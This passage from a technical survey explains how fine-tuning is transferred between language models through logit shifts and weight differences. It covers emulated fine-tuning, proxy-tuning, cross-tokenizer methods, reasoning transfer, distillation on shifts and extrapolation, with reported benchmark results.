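This shortcut is exact if the recipient is the small base model, because multiplying its probabilities by the ratio gives the small tuned model's probabilities, which add up to 1. With a different recipient, the products at each step usually don't add up to 1, and dividing by their sum discards information about how good the available continuations are.

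Suppose an answer has an opening, either worked steps or a direct reply, followed by a result that is right or wrong. The small base model chooses each opening half the time and is right half the time after either. Tuning doesn't change how often it chooses each opening, but makes it right 80% of the time. The large base model also chooses each opening half the time, but it is right 90% of the time after worked steps and 10% of the time after a direct reply.

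Applying the formula to whole answers makes the large model choose worked steps 74% of the time and get 80% of its answers right. If the formula is applied token by token instead, the large model uses each opening 50% of the time, because the small pair's shift favors neither. It then gets 64% right, up from 50% without the shift, but the token-by-token version can't steer it toward the opening that works better for it.

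Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a general account of the problem. They show that for a tuned model and its starting model, each token's log ratio satisfies

β log(π*/π_ref) = reward for the token + V(after) − V(before)

where V is the future reward that the model can expect from that point in the text, allowing for the KL penalty. Over a whole answer, each V cancels against the next, leaving the total reward and a term that depends only on the prompt. For a single token, the change in V remains, and it describes the small model's prospects. The large model may have quite different prospects after the same token, as it did after the two openings. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in reward models that learn from the correctness of complete solutions but then score unfinished ones.

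The loss can be severe in related methods. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who are both. Across 200 generated completions, multiplying the probabilities of whole completions gave scores that had a correlation of 0.958 with those from a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. Multiplying and rescaling token by token gave a correlation of 0.090. The token-by-token version overrated "a great guy" and underrated "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts.

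Chan and colleagues reduce the error with sequential Monte Carlo. Their method generates several answers in parallel, ten in their main experiments, and keeps a running weight for each that corrects for the rescaling. From time to time it drops answers with low weights and copies those with high ones. When they combined models by multiplication, closer approximations usually came with higher accuracy. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that leaving out the weights made the approximation significantly worse.

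Generating many answers at once multiplies the computation for a method that already needs three models. These experiments also did not divide by an untuned model's probabilities, so the error for logit shifts could be smaller or larger. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that they use an approximation but do not measure its effect.

### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues wanted to find out how increasing model size in pretraining and in fine-tuning each affects the result. Comparing ordinary models cannot separate the two effects, because developers pretrain and fine-tune each model at the same size. Logit shifts allowed the researchers to combine pretraining at one size with fine-tuning at another. They call adding a small pair's shift to a large base model up-scaling, and adding a large pair's shift to a small base model down-scaling. Down-scaling is useful only for research,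 since anyone who has the large tuned model would do better to use it directly.

The experiments used three model families from 2023. The Llama 2 models were the 7B and 70B base models and Meta's chat versions, and the Falcon models were 7B and 180B. The Llama 1 models were the 7B and 65B base models and Vicuna, a version of Llama 1 that outside developers fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations shared by users. The largest Vicuna had 33B weights, so no Vicuna matched the size of the 65B base model.

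The test questions were 256 everyday requests from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and measured helpfulness by estimating the chance that a very critical user would be completely satisfied. GPT-4 and human raters agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error.

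The researchers set the small tuned model's score to 0 and the large tuned model's to 1. Averaged over the families and datasets, up-scaling achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy but a smaller part of the improvement in helpfulness. Down-scaling improved helpfulness more than accuracy. They conclude that larger pretraining mostly adds knowledge, while larger fine-tuning mostly makes answers more helpful. This matches the Yo-Yo Ma example, where the large base model supplied the city and the small pair supplied the form of the answer.

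The experiment supports a difference in degree more than a clean division. Up-scaling also improved helpfulness somewhat, and the measures of helpfulness and correctness overlap because a user who wants a correct answer will be less satisfied with a wrong one. Like other evidence from 2023 chat models, the finding may not extend to reasoning models.

Mitchell and colleagues also mixed two shifts. From Llama 2 7B, they trained one model with DPO on judgments of helpfulness and another on judgments of harmlessness. They then combined the two implicit rewards:

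reward = λ · helpful reward + (1 − λ) · harmless reward

The two goals conflict, for example, when a user asks how to steal a neighbor's guitars. Raising λ from 0 to 1 moved the model smoothly from cautious to helpful, with no retraining. Adding the same mixtures to the 70B base model gave more helpful answers for a given rate of harmful ones. Like the strength, λ can change from one request to the next, but this version requires four models: the large base, the small base and the two tuned models.

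To reduce the running time, the researchers adapted speculative decoding. The small tuned model writes a block of tokens by itself. The large and small base models then process the block in one pass, which is much faster than producing the tokens one by one, and the software computes what the full formula would have chosen at each position. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement and starts again from there. The final text is identical to the slower procedure's output.

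With blocks of eight tokens, the speed for Llama 2 rose from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second on the everyday requests and from 6.1 to 15.1 on the Reddit questions, the latter a speedup of almost 2.5 times. Blocks of 16 were slower than blocks of eight, presumably because more of the proposed tokens were discarded. On the Reddit questions, the 70B chat model by itself produced 9.3 tokens per second, though speculative decoding could speed that model up too.

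The technique works because the small tuned model and the up-scaled model agree on most tokens. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, their token probabilities differed substantially at only two points, one of them in the calorie figure. The large model seems to matter most at a few points where the answer depends on a fact.

To guard against huge ratios for very unlikely tokens, like the nonsense token in contrastive decoding, Mitchell and colleagues tried applying the large model's influence only to the smallest set of tokens that together held 95% of the small tuned model's probability. Errors per answer fell slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289, but tighter cutoffs of 90% and 80% raised them to 0.352 and 0.348. Helpfulness barely changed. The paper describes this truncation as a mild improvement, but one better result and two worse ones give little reason to use it for Llama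 2.

Unlikely tokens also dominated the raw log ratios when *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared base models from different developers, so the paper multiplies each ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. This makes it easier to find the tokens on which the two models differ most, but the paper uses it for analysis, not for generating text.

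### Proxy-tuning

Liu and colleagues measured how close the method comes to real post-training on standard tests. In their main experiment, they steered the Llama 2 70B base model with the logit shift between the 7B base model and its chat version. AlpacaFarm is a set of 805 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 compares each answer to one from an older OpenAI model. ToxiGen measures how often a model continues a list of hateful statements with more of the same, so lower scores are better. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. All scores are percentages.

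| Test | 70B base | 7B Chat alone | 70B base + shift | 70B Chat | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

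Liu and colleagues report closing 88% of the gap on average (the scores in the table give 87%), but this is less impressive given that using 7B Chat alone instead of the 70B base model would have closed 76%. The base model scored very low on several tests because it did not respond to instructions, a problem that any chat model fixes.

For a user who already has 7B Chat, the more relevant measure is how much of the gap to 70B Chat the method closes. Adding the shift gave better results than either model alone, but it closed only 70% of that gap on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM8K arithmetic problems and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

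On open-ended TruthfulQA, the steered model's answers were true 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for 70B Chat and 60.0% for the base model, and they were informative almost as often. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage its knowledge, while logit shifts leave it intact. But 7B Chat also outscored 70B Chat on this test, so the advantage may instead have come from the small model's way of answering. On the multiple-choice version, which leaves less room for style, 70B Chat scored 9 points higher than the steered model.

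Liu and colleagues also gave the small chat model a different prompt from the two base models, because chat models expect special markers around the user's message. For TruthfulQA, they also instructed the chat models to be honest and avoid false information, which greatly improved those models' scores. The shift on that test therefore includes the effects of both the instruction and the tuning. Giving the base models the same instruction would have helped to separate the two.

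Adding the shift to the 13B base model changed the most likely next token at between 13.5% and 24.6% of positions, depending on the test, and most often near the start of an answer. Using the shift only for the first few tokens was not enough, because the base model soon went back to repeating itself. On TruthfulQA, the words it promoted most included "Here", "Additionally" and "common", as in "is a common myth".

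In arithmetic answers, the shift raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up a step, and 0.056 on the right side, where it gives the result. On one problem about selling eggs, the base model replied only "$16". With the shift, it wrote out the steps and reached the correct answer, $18. Liu and colleagues read these results as evidence that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style, and adds little knowledge.

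The method also worked for fine-tuning on a single task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on 88,000 trivia questions and 7,500 arithmetic problems, then added each shift to the 70B base model. Accuracy on trivia rose from 45.2% to 62.7%, close to the 63.1% from fine-tuning the 70B model directly. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 9.6% to 53.9%, compared with 67.9% for direct fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 7B models scored 55.8% on trivia and 40.6% on arithmetic, so using the larger base model improved accuracy considerably on both tasks. With the shift added, more than 99.7% of arithmetic answers ended in the format of the training data, with the result after four hash marks. The base models had never been trained on that format, so a shift can make very unlikely tokens likely.

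The shift worked less well for programming. The donor was Code Llama Python 7B, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on code. Liu and colleagues gave each model ten attempts at every problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. On HumanEval, the shift raised the 70B base model from 62.0% to 70.7%, but Code Llama 7B alone scored 68.9% and the directly trained 70B version scored 89.2%. In three of the four combinations of recipient and test, the small code model alone did better than the larger model with the shift added. Liu and colleagues suspect that general pretraining at a larger scale adds little once a small model has specialized. Because the small tuned model may do better alone and takes much less compute to run, it is always worth testing by itself first.

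They also tried to update GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, using 3,531 multiple-choice questions about later news. The donor was Llama 2 7B, trained further on articles that a search engine had returned for those same questions. Adding the donor's logit shift raised GPT-3.5's score from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the donor itself scored only 37.2%. A weak model can therefore improve a much stronger one when it has been trained on information the stronger one lacks. But this setting was easy for the donor, because a real update would have to use general news without knowing the questions in advance.

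### Running costs and a two-model version

The main difference between the two papers is that Mitchell and colleagues measured improvement over the small tuned model, while Liu and colleagues measured it over the large base model. Their respective figures of "nearly 70%" and "88%" are therefore not comparable. Mitchell and colleagues also used log probabilities where Liu and colleagues used raw logits, but both give the same probabilities after the softmax.

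As with running time, the relative memory overhead falls as the recipient grows. A pair of 7B models adds 20% to the weights held in memory for a 70B recipient, but more than doubles them for a 13B one. An operator who could fine-tune the large model, or download a tuned version, would usually get better results and lower running costs. Logit shifts make more sense when neither is possible or affordable.

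In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of models from three to two. They train a separate reward model, which outputs one number per token, instead of fine-tuning a small model and later subtracting its base. During training, they add these numbers to the small base model's log probabilities and adjust only the reward model until the sum predicts the training answers well. Afterward, they add the reward model's output to a larger base model's log probabilities.

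They tested this on Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3, and found accuracy comparable to emulated fine-tuning. With a 7B donor and Llama 2 13B as the recipient, generating a token took 27.8 milliseconds, compared with 39.8 for emulated fine-tuning and 26.0 for the base model alone. With a 1B donor and Llama 3 8B, the method saved less time, taking 22.7 milliseconds compared with 24.4 for emulated fine-tuning, because the small models accounted for less of the total. The drawback is that the reward model has to be trained, whereas emulated fine-tuning works with pairs of base and chat models that developers have already released.

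Chijiwa and colleagues also prove that if the old and new base models give similar probabilities, and the reward for any one token is not too extreme, the two steered models will be similar. This is reassuring for a minor update to a base model, but it is of little use when moving from a 1B model to an 8B one, because the larger model is chosen for its different and better predictions.

In HumanEval tests by Chijiwa and colleagues, adding the reward model to the Falcon 3 7B and 10B base models lowered their scores. The 1B donor had barely improved at programming during its own training, and the researchers conclude that its reward acted as noise in the larger models. A shift can carry over only what the small model learned, so it is worth checking first whether the donor itself improved.

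The method has continued to work on newer models. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1B OLMo 2 models, and the steered model consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

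## Logit shifts for reasoning, and across tokenizers and model families

Adding a logit shift as Liu and colleagues do requires running three models with the same vocabulary for every token. The method can also work less well than expected, because tuning partly corrects the small model's own mistakes, and the shift applies those corrections even to a large model that never made the mistakes.

Suppose the task is to label news articles as "sports" or "business", and the right label for one article is "sports". In this invented example, the small model gives "sports" a probability of 85% before tuning and 55% after, because tuning made it choose "sports" less often. The large model gives "sports" 60%, so it and the tuned small model both choose correctly. But applying the small model's shift to the large model multiplies the probability of "sports" by 0.55/0.85 and that of "business" by 0.45/0.15.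 After normalization, "sports" gets only 24%, so the combination wrongly chooses "business".

*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (ICLR 2026) found that proxy-tuning can do worse than either model alone when the two differ greatly in what they learned in pretraining. Its method adds an intermediate model to guide the small model's tuning, and doesn't need access to the large model until deployment. This suits settings where the large model is unavailable during tuning, such as a phone that tunes a small model on private data and queries a remote one. In tests of language modeling, topic classification and question answering, the method raised accuracy by up to 5% and lowered perplexity by up to 6 points compared with plain proxy-tuning.

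### Combining models byte by byte

Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens, so their lists of logits don't line up. But computers store all text as bytes, which have only 256 possible values. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* introduces ByteSampler, which converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte.

Suppose the text so far ends in "hypot". The software lists the token sequences that spell out the text and run past its end, keeping only those that the model's tokenizer could produce. It multiplies the token probabilities along each sequence. Say this gives 0.006 for "hypothesis", 0.002 for "hypothetical" and 0.002 for "hypotenuse". It then groups the sequences by the byte that follows "hypot", adds the probabilities in each group and rescales, so "h" gets 80% and "e" gets 20%. After the same conversion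 for the other two models, all three have probabilities for the same 256 bytes, and the usual logit-shift formula works. The software picks a byte, adds it to the text and repeats.

Giving the model the unfinished word and asking for the next token works poorly, because models are rarely trained on words cut at unusual places. Given "Hello wor", OLMo 2 1B assigns "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because its tokenizer always encodes " world" as one token. Given just "Hello", the model assigns " world" a probability of 0.03. On English text cut at random points, this approach predicted the next character correctly 29% of the time, compared with 82% for ByteSampler.

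The test of post-training transfer used OLMo 2 1B and its instruction-tuned version as the donor and the Llama 3.1 8B base model as the recipient. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B + shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The arithmetic result is the most impressive, since the combination scored 21 points higher than either model alone. Lin and colleagues measured 86.5% for Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. As far as scores from separate studies can be compared, a 1B model from another developer supplied about two-thirds of the improvement that Meta's post-training did. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow open-ended instructions, the combination only tied with the donor, so the larger recipient added nothing. The MMLU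 gain probably comes mostly from knowledge the recipient already had, since Lin and colleagues measured 66.8% for the same base model. The recipient's starting score was close to chance here because the test gave no examples and required written reasoning.

ByteSampler's main drawback is that it is slow. English text in these tests averaged 4.5 characters per token, so the models take four or five steps to write a token's worth of text, which would normally take one. ByteSampler also works only with tokenizers based on byte-pair encoding, though most open models use these. It suits comparisons of post-training recipes across model families, where accuracy matters more than speed, but it is expensive to run in a busy service.

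### Matching tokens between vocabularies

A vocabulary bridge keeps generation at the token level. It is a table, built once, that pairs tokens in the donor's vocabulary with similar tokens in the recipient's, so that a shift computed for one can be applied to the other. The simplest version pairs only identical tokens and leaves the rest without a shift. A common alternative also pairs each remaining token with the one it can be turned into with the fewest single-character edits.

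Tokens with similar spellings can have unrelated meanings, however. *Cross-model Control* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "ultimate", which this method can pair with "estimate" instead of "ultimately" because both are two changes away. The paper's version first looks for tokens that begin with "ultimate" or that "ultimate" begins with, then picks the closest, "ultimately". In a test on Mistral 7B, this preference raised the win rate on instructions from 30.2% to 33.3%.

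Even with better token pairs, a single token in one model may correspond to several in the other. In *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024) mapped token sequences between vocabularies using the fewest-changes rule, and the results overlapped with the correct sequences by only 42% on average. They suspect the donor then has to continue from token sequences unlike any in its training.

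The 2026 paper *Logit Grafting* nevertheless reports that a shift from a 1.5B Qwen model, passed through a vocabulary bridge, raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 15%. Within one family, where no bridge is necessary, adding a 1.5B model's shift to a 7B base model recovered 84–92% of the gap to the fully post-trained 7B model on mathematics tests. However, the grafted 7B model outperformed its 1.5B donor only in "several settings", so in others the donor alone may have done as well.

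The shift changed only 4–13% of the generated tokens, mostly where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. The share was higher in Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 2. A few changed tokens can still change the rest of an answer, because every later token depends on them.

### Long reasoning from a small guide

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering, as they try approaches, check steps and fix errors. Reproducing this behavior with a logit shift is harder than changing the tone of a reply, because the shift has to keep working over a long text. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a small reasoning model can guide a large model that was not trained to reason this way, using a method called ThinkLogit.

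Their guide was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on long solutions written by its reasoning model R1. They added the difference between those two models' logits to the logits of Qwen2.5 32B. In one example, the 32B model would have continued with "Now" or "We", but the shift made it write "Wait" instead and reconsider its last step.

The table compares the result with two 32B models that were themselves trained for reasoning, s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 800,000. AMC 2023 is another mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Each score is the average percentage over eight attempts per problem.

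| Test | Guide alone | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 32B + shift | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
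| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

On average, the shift closed 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B and 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On every test, it outperformed both models it combined, although on AIME 2025 it barely beat the guide, which is about one-twentieth of the recipient's size. These percentages are much lower than those for ordinary chat and mathematics. This fits the results from adding weight differences to diffusion models, where long reasoning also transferred less completely than instruction following.

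A limit of 8,192 tokens per answer makes these scores harder to interpret, because it probably cut off many reasoning attempts before they reached an answer. The 1.5B guide scores 16.2% on AIME 2024 here, while *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 28.5% for it. With a higher limit, both the combined model and the fully trained ones would probably score higher, and the share of the gap recovered could rise or fall.

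Longer answers alone do not explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues also forced the 32B model to continue by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. It wrote more but often repeated the same conclusion. Putting one long worked solution in the prompt also lengthened the answers without matching ThinkLogit's accuracy.

In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues applied the shift only after the first 100 tokens. Starting immediately caused repetitive answers and the lowest accuracy, while waiting much longer than 200 tokens let the recipient produce its usual short solutions. Liu and colleagues had found that a chat shift changed the most tokens near the start of an answer. A reasoning shift may therefore need different timing, and a user should test several starting points before concluding that a transfer has failed.

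Shifts from reinforcement learning had smaller effects. DeepScaleR-1.5B, made by further training the 1.5B guide, scored 30.0% on AIME 2024. Adding the shift from that training to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B raised its score from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, the gains are about four and seven more correct answers out of 240, so they could be due to chance.

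Zhang and colleagues also used a fewest-changes vocabulary bridge to guide models from three other developers. All three improved on MATH-500, and EXAONE 3.5 32B gained the most, 25.9 points. In the earlier version, the same guide raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on AMC 2023 only from 53.8% to 55.8%, while its answers grew from about 2,400 to 3,200 tokens.

The researchers adapted the guide to its recipient by training it with DPO on 10,000 pairs of mathematics answers. Each pair taught the guide to prefer one model's correct answer to the other's wrong one, with the large model correct in some pairs and the guide correct in the rest. The average over the six tests rose only from 42.5% to 43.5%, and the programming score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. On AMC 2023, training on both kinds of pair raised the score from 62.2% to 63.7%, but training on either kind alone lowered it to 57.2% or less. The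 extra training seems worthwhile only for someone who has suitable data and cares about a single domain.

Without it, ThinkLogit adds little overhead. The two small models increase the memory needed for weights by about a tenth, and a prototype that ran the models one after another produced about 25% fewer tokens per second. That overhead is worthwhile if the recipient is too large to train and, unlike the one tested here, has no fully trained counterpart to download.

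### Training a network to produce the shift

A developer can train one network to output the logit shift directly, instead of subtracting one model's logits from another's at every step. Chijiwa and colleagues' reward model does this, and two 2024 projects explored the idea earlier on Llama 2.

Wu and colleagues began by observing that fine-tuning on the same data shifts different models' logits in similar ways. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on the same instructions and measured the distance between the shifts. The distance between the shifts of Mistral and the 7B Llama was 1.05, compared with 4.76 when Llama was fine-tuned on arithmetic instead. The training data affected the shift more than the model did, even when the models came from different families.

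They then attached a network with 110 million weights to a frozen Llama 2 7B and trained the network on 52,000 instructions, so that the sum of the two models' outputs predicted good answers. Afterward, they added the same network's output to the outputs of other models. The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
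|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.2 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| + shift from a pair of 110M models | 8.5 | 10.5 | 8.6 | – |
| + trained 110M network | 30.4 | 39.0 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| Own fine-tuning | 68.2 | 75.2 | – | 79.9 |

The trained network did far better than a pair of models of the same size. A 110M model generates poor text even after tuning, so its shift carries little useful information, whereas the trained network only has to adjust the output of a competent model. The comparison puts proxy-tuning at a disadvantage, though, because Liu and colleagues used 7B donors. The network also recovered only 36% to 48% of the gain from each model's own fine-tuning.

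Lu and colleagues used larger networks, which they call value networks, and initialized them with pretrained weights. A single added layer could imitate a chat assistant's style but solved problems poorly, and a randomly initialized 7B network did only slightly better. Predicting the shift evidently requires a good deal of language ability.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations from 1 to 10, Llama 2 13B scored 6.34 with a 7B value network trained alongside Llama 2 7B, and 6.23 after its own fine-tuning. Llama 2 70B scored 6.56 with the same network and 7.08 after its own fine-tuning. Other behaviors transferred less well. With the network, the 70B model gave toxic answers 43.6% of the time in one test, compared with 0% after its own fine-tuning. Code Llama 7B scored 26.8% on HumanEval with the network and 43.6% with its own fine-tuning, so the network apparently interfered with its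 ability to program.

Small value networks also learned to correct the weak model they trained with. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a penalty on the size of the shift:

loss = prediction error + λ · Σᵢ |shift for token i|

When a 1.1B network was applied to the 70B model, adding the penalty raised the GSM8K score from 12.4% to 24.9%. But it also raised the share of toxic answers from 42.1% to 70.0%, presumably because the penalty shrinks the shifts and so leaves more of the base model's behavior in place.

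Training a network for a single recipient makes little sense if the developer could fine-tune that recipient instead. It is worthwhile when one organization has the data and several others have models to adapt, since a 110M network is easy to distribute and adds under 2% to the weights of a 7B model. Getting close to the results of full fine-tuning requires a larger network, which takes more compute to run. Transferring a network to another model family remains unreliable. When Lu and colleagues moved 1.1B value networks from Llama 2's vocabulary to Llama 3, only the one trained on a sequence of three recipients produced acceptable text.

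### Turning the shift into training

A developer who can train the recipient can avoid extra running costs altogether by using the shift as a training signal. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, call the small donor a proxy. (The July 2026 version of the method was named PUST.) They first improve the proxy with reinforcement learning. The recipient then writes its own answers to training problems, and the proxy's before and after versions assign probabilities to the possible tokens at each position. Training adjusts the recipient to maximize the average of

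log(p⁺/p⁻) − λ · log(p_new/p_old)

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the tuned and untuned proxy's probabilities for a token, and p_new and p_old are the recipient's current and original ones. The first term is the proxy's implicit reward, and the second is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. At any one position, the best solution is

p_new ∝ p_old · (p⁺/p⁻)^(1/λ)

This is the logit-shift formula with a strength of 1/λ. Training therefore builds roughly the same shift into the recipient's weights, so the recipient runs at normal speed and no longer needs the proxy at inference.

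The usual alternative, on-policy distillation, trains the recipient to match the tuned small model itself, so the recipient also picks up the small model's weaknesses. Feng and colleagues, who independently developed a similar method, tested both approaches on R1-Distill-7B, which started at 56.7% on AIME 2024. Imitating a 1.5B model that scored 51.3% lowered its score to about 50%, while learning from that model's shift raised it to 63.1%.

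Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with signals from three donors. The table shows average percentages over four mathematics competitions. The 8B model started at 17.3% and reached 44.5% after 400 steps of its own reinforcement learning.

| Donor | Tuned donor alone | 8B imitating the donor | 8B trained on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 25.5 | 28.3 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.5 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
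| Skywork-OR1-Math 7B | 45.2 | 44.1 | 52.5 |

The logit shift outperformed imitation in every comparison. With the 1.7B donor, it recovered 71% of the gain from direct reinforcement learning, and the recipient scored 11 points higher than the donor. The result with the 4B donor is less useful in practice, because the 8B recipient scored only one point higher than a model half its size. The Skywork donor comes from the older Qwen2.5 generation, so its result shows that a newer model can benefit from post-training done on its predecessor.

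Over 2,048 answers, the small model's shift in token scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with the change that reinforcement learning made in the 8B model. The average correlation was 0.46 for the signal that imitation uses, which mixes the donor's improvement with the original differences between the models.

Much of the improvement in Fu and colleagues' experiments may come from reasoning ability that Alibaba had already trained into the models. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning, and Fu and colleagues turned the reasoning mode off. Their Qwen3 1.7B scored 11.9% on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning and 35.6% after. Feng and colleagues report 48.3% for Qwen3 1.7B before any further training, presumably with the mode on. Their method raised Qwen3 1.7B to 58.3%, and Qwen3 4B from 72.5% to 77.6%. These gains are smaller, but harder to attribute to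 reasoning ability the models already had.

Related distillation methods support this approach. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a weak pair's logit shift to a strong base model's logits, then trains the strong model to match the result. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), which uses the difference between a teacher and its base model, outperformed ordinary on-policy distillation on Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

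When Fu and colleagues trained one recipient on the signals for mathematics, programming and instruction following together, the first two improved slightly over training on each alone, but instruction following fell from 45.1% to 38.8%. The method also requires a shared vocabulary, so it does not work between models with different tokenizers.

Training on a donor's shift saves time only if the donor already exists or is reused for enough recipients. On eight A100 GPUs, training the 8B model on the 4B donor's shift took about 25 hours, compared with 165 hours for direct reinforcement learning. But training the donor for 500 steps took 193 hours, because each step was only slightly faster than on the 8B model. Including the donor's training, the method takes longer than direct training for one recipient but less time for two or more. If the donor trains for 1,200 steps, it takes at least four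 recipients to save time. The 1,200-step run may be the fairer comparison, because the donor needed that many steps to match direct training in Fu and colleagues' study of training budgets.

The savings are much larger when someone else has already released a suitable donor pair. Feng and colleagues improved Qwen3 1.7B in about 4 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Polaris, the project they compare against, reached a similar score by running reinforcement learning on the same model for at least a week on 32 A100s.

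## Choosing how strongly to apply a difference, including beyond full strength

Most of the transfers described so far used a strength of 1, which applies the difference unchanged. Other strengths sometimes work better. Huang and colleagues had to halve the chat vector to make Chinese-LLaMA reply in Chinese, while Lin, Xiong and colleagues got their best results with preference training when they applied the difference at strengths of 2 to 4.

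Interpolation means using a strength between 0 and 1. If the recipient is the donor's own starting model, the result lies on the straight line between the checkpoints from before and after training. Extrapolation means using a strength above 1, which moves the model past the trained checkpoint in the same direction. A negative strength moves it the opposite way, as Ilharco and colleagues did to reduce toxicity. The same terms apply to logits, where a strength of 0.5 gives scores halfway between those of the untuned and tuned models. Some papers measure strength from the trained model instead of the starting one, so their 0.3 is a strength of 1.3 here.

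### Strength and the KL penalty

For logits, strength has an exact meaning in the reinforcement learning objective behind emulated fine-tuning, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ratio between the best model's probabilities and the starting model's, π*/π_ref, is proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Raising the ratio to the power α gives exp(αr/β), so

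π_ref · (π*/π_ref)^α ∝ π_ref · exp(r / (β/α))

The right-hand side is the best model for a penalty of β/α, so doubling the strength gives the best model for the same reward and half the penalty. In the earlier example with two answers and rewards of 1 and 0, a β of 1 raised the better answer from 50% to 73%. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.46 for the better answer and 0.54 for the other. Doubling the strength squares these ratios. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the better answer has a probability of 88%, the same as with a β of 0.5.

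Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) build on this result in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* and credit it to an earlier method called DeRa. The result is exact only for the probabilities of whole answers. Scaling the shift token by token is an approximation, for the same reason as in emulated fine-tuning. The reward r is the implicit one, which includes any mistakes or bad habits the model picked up in training, so a higher strength amplifies those too.

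Scaling a weight difference follows no such rule. In the two-weight example, where the output is a × b, adding the difference (0.1, 0.2) to weights of (2, 1) raised the output by 0.52. At a strength of 10, the weights become (3, 3) and the output rises by 7, not 5.2, because each change also alters the effect of the other. In a network with many layers, the result may not correspond to any value of β. For a small enough difference, though, the logits change nearly in proportion to the strength, so doubling the weight difference roughly doubles the logit shift.

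### Extrapolating preference training

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, suspected that developers were stopping preference training too early. When they mixed the weights of a supervised model with those of the same model after DPO or RLHF, the mixture usually earned a reward between the two. They reasoned that the preference-trained model might itself be a point partway between the supervised model and a better one. Their method, ExPO, continues along the line:

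new weights = W_pref + a(W_pref − W_sft)

Here W_sft and W_pref are the weights before and after preference training, and the strength is 1 + a. To first order, a small step past W_pref helps if people's approval of the model's answers was still rising along the direction from W_sft to W_pref when training ended. The KL penalty is one reason to expect this, because it keeps the model from reaching the point where its reward would peak.

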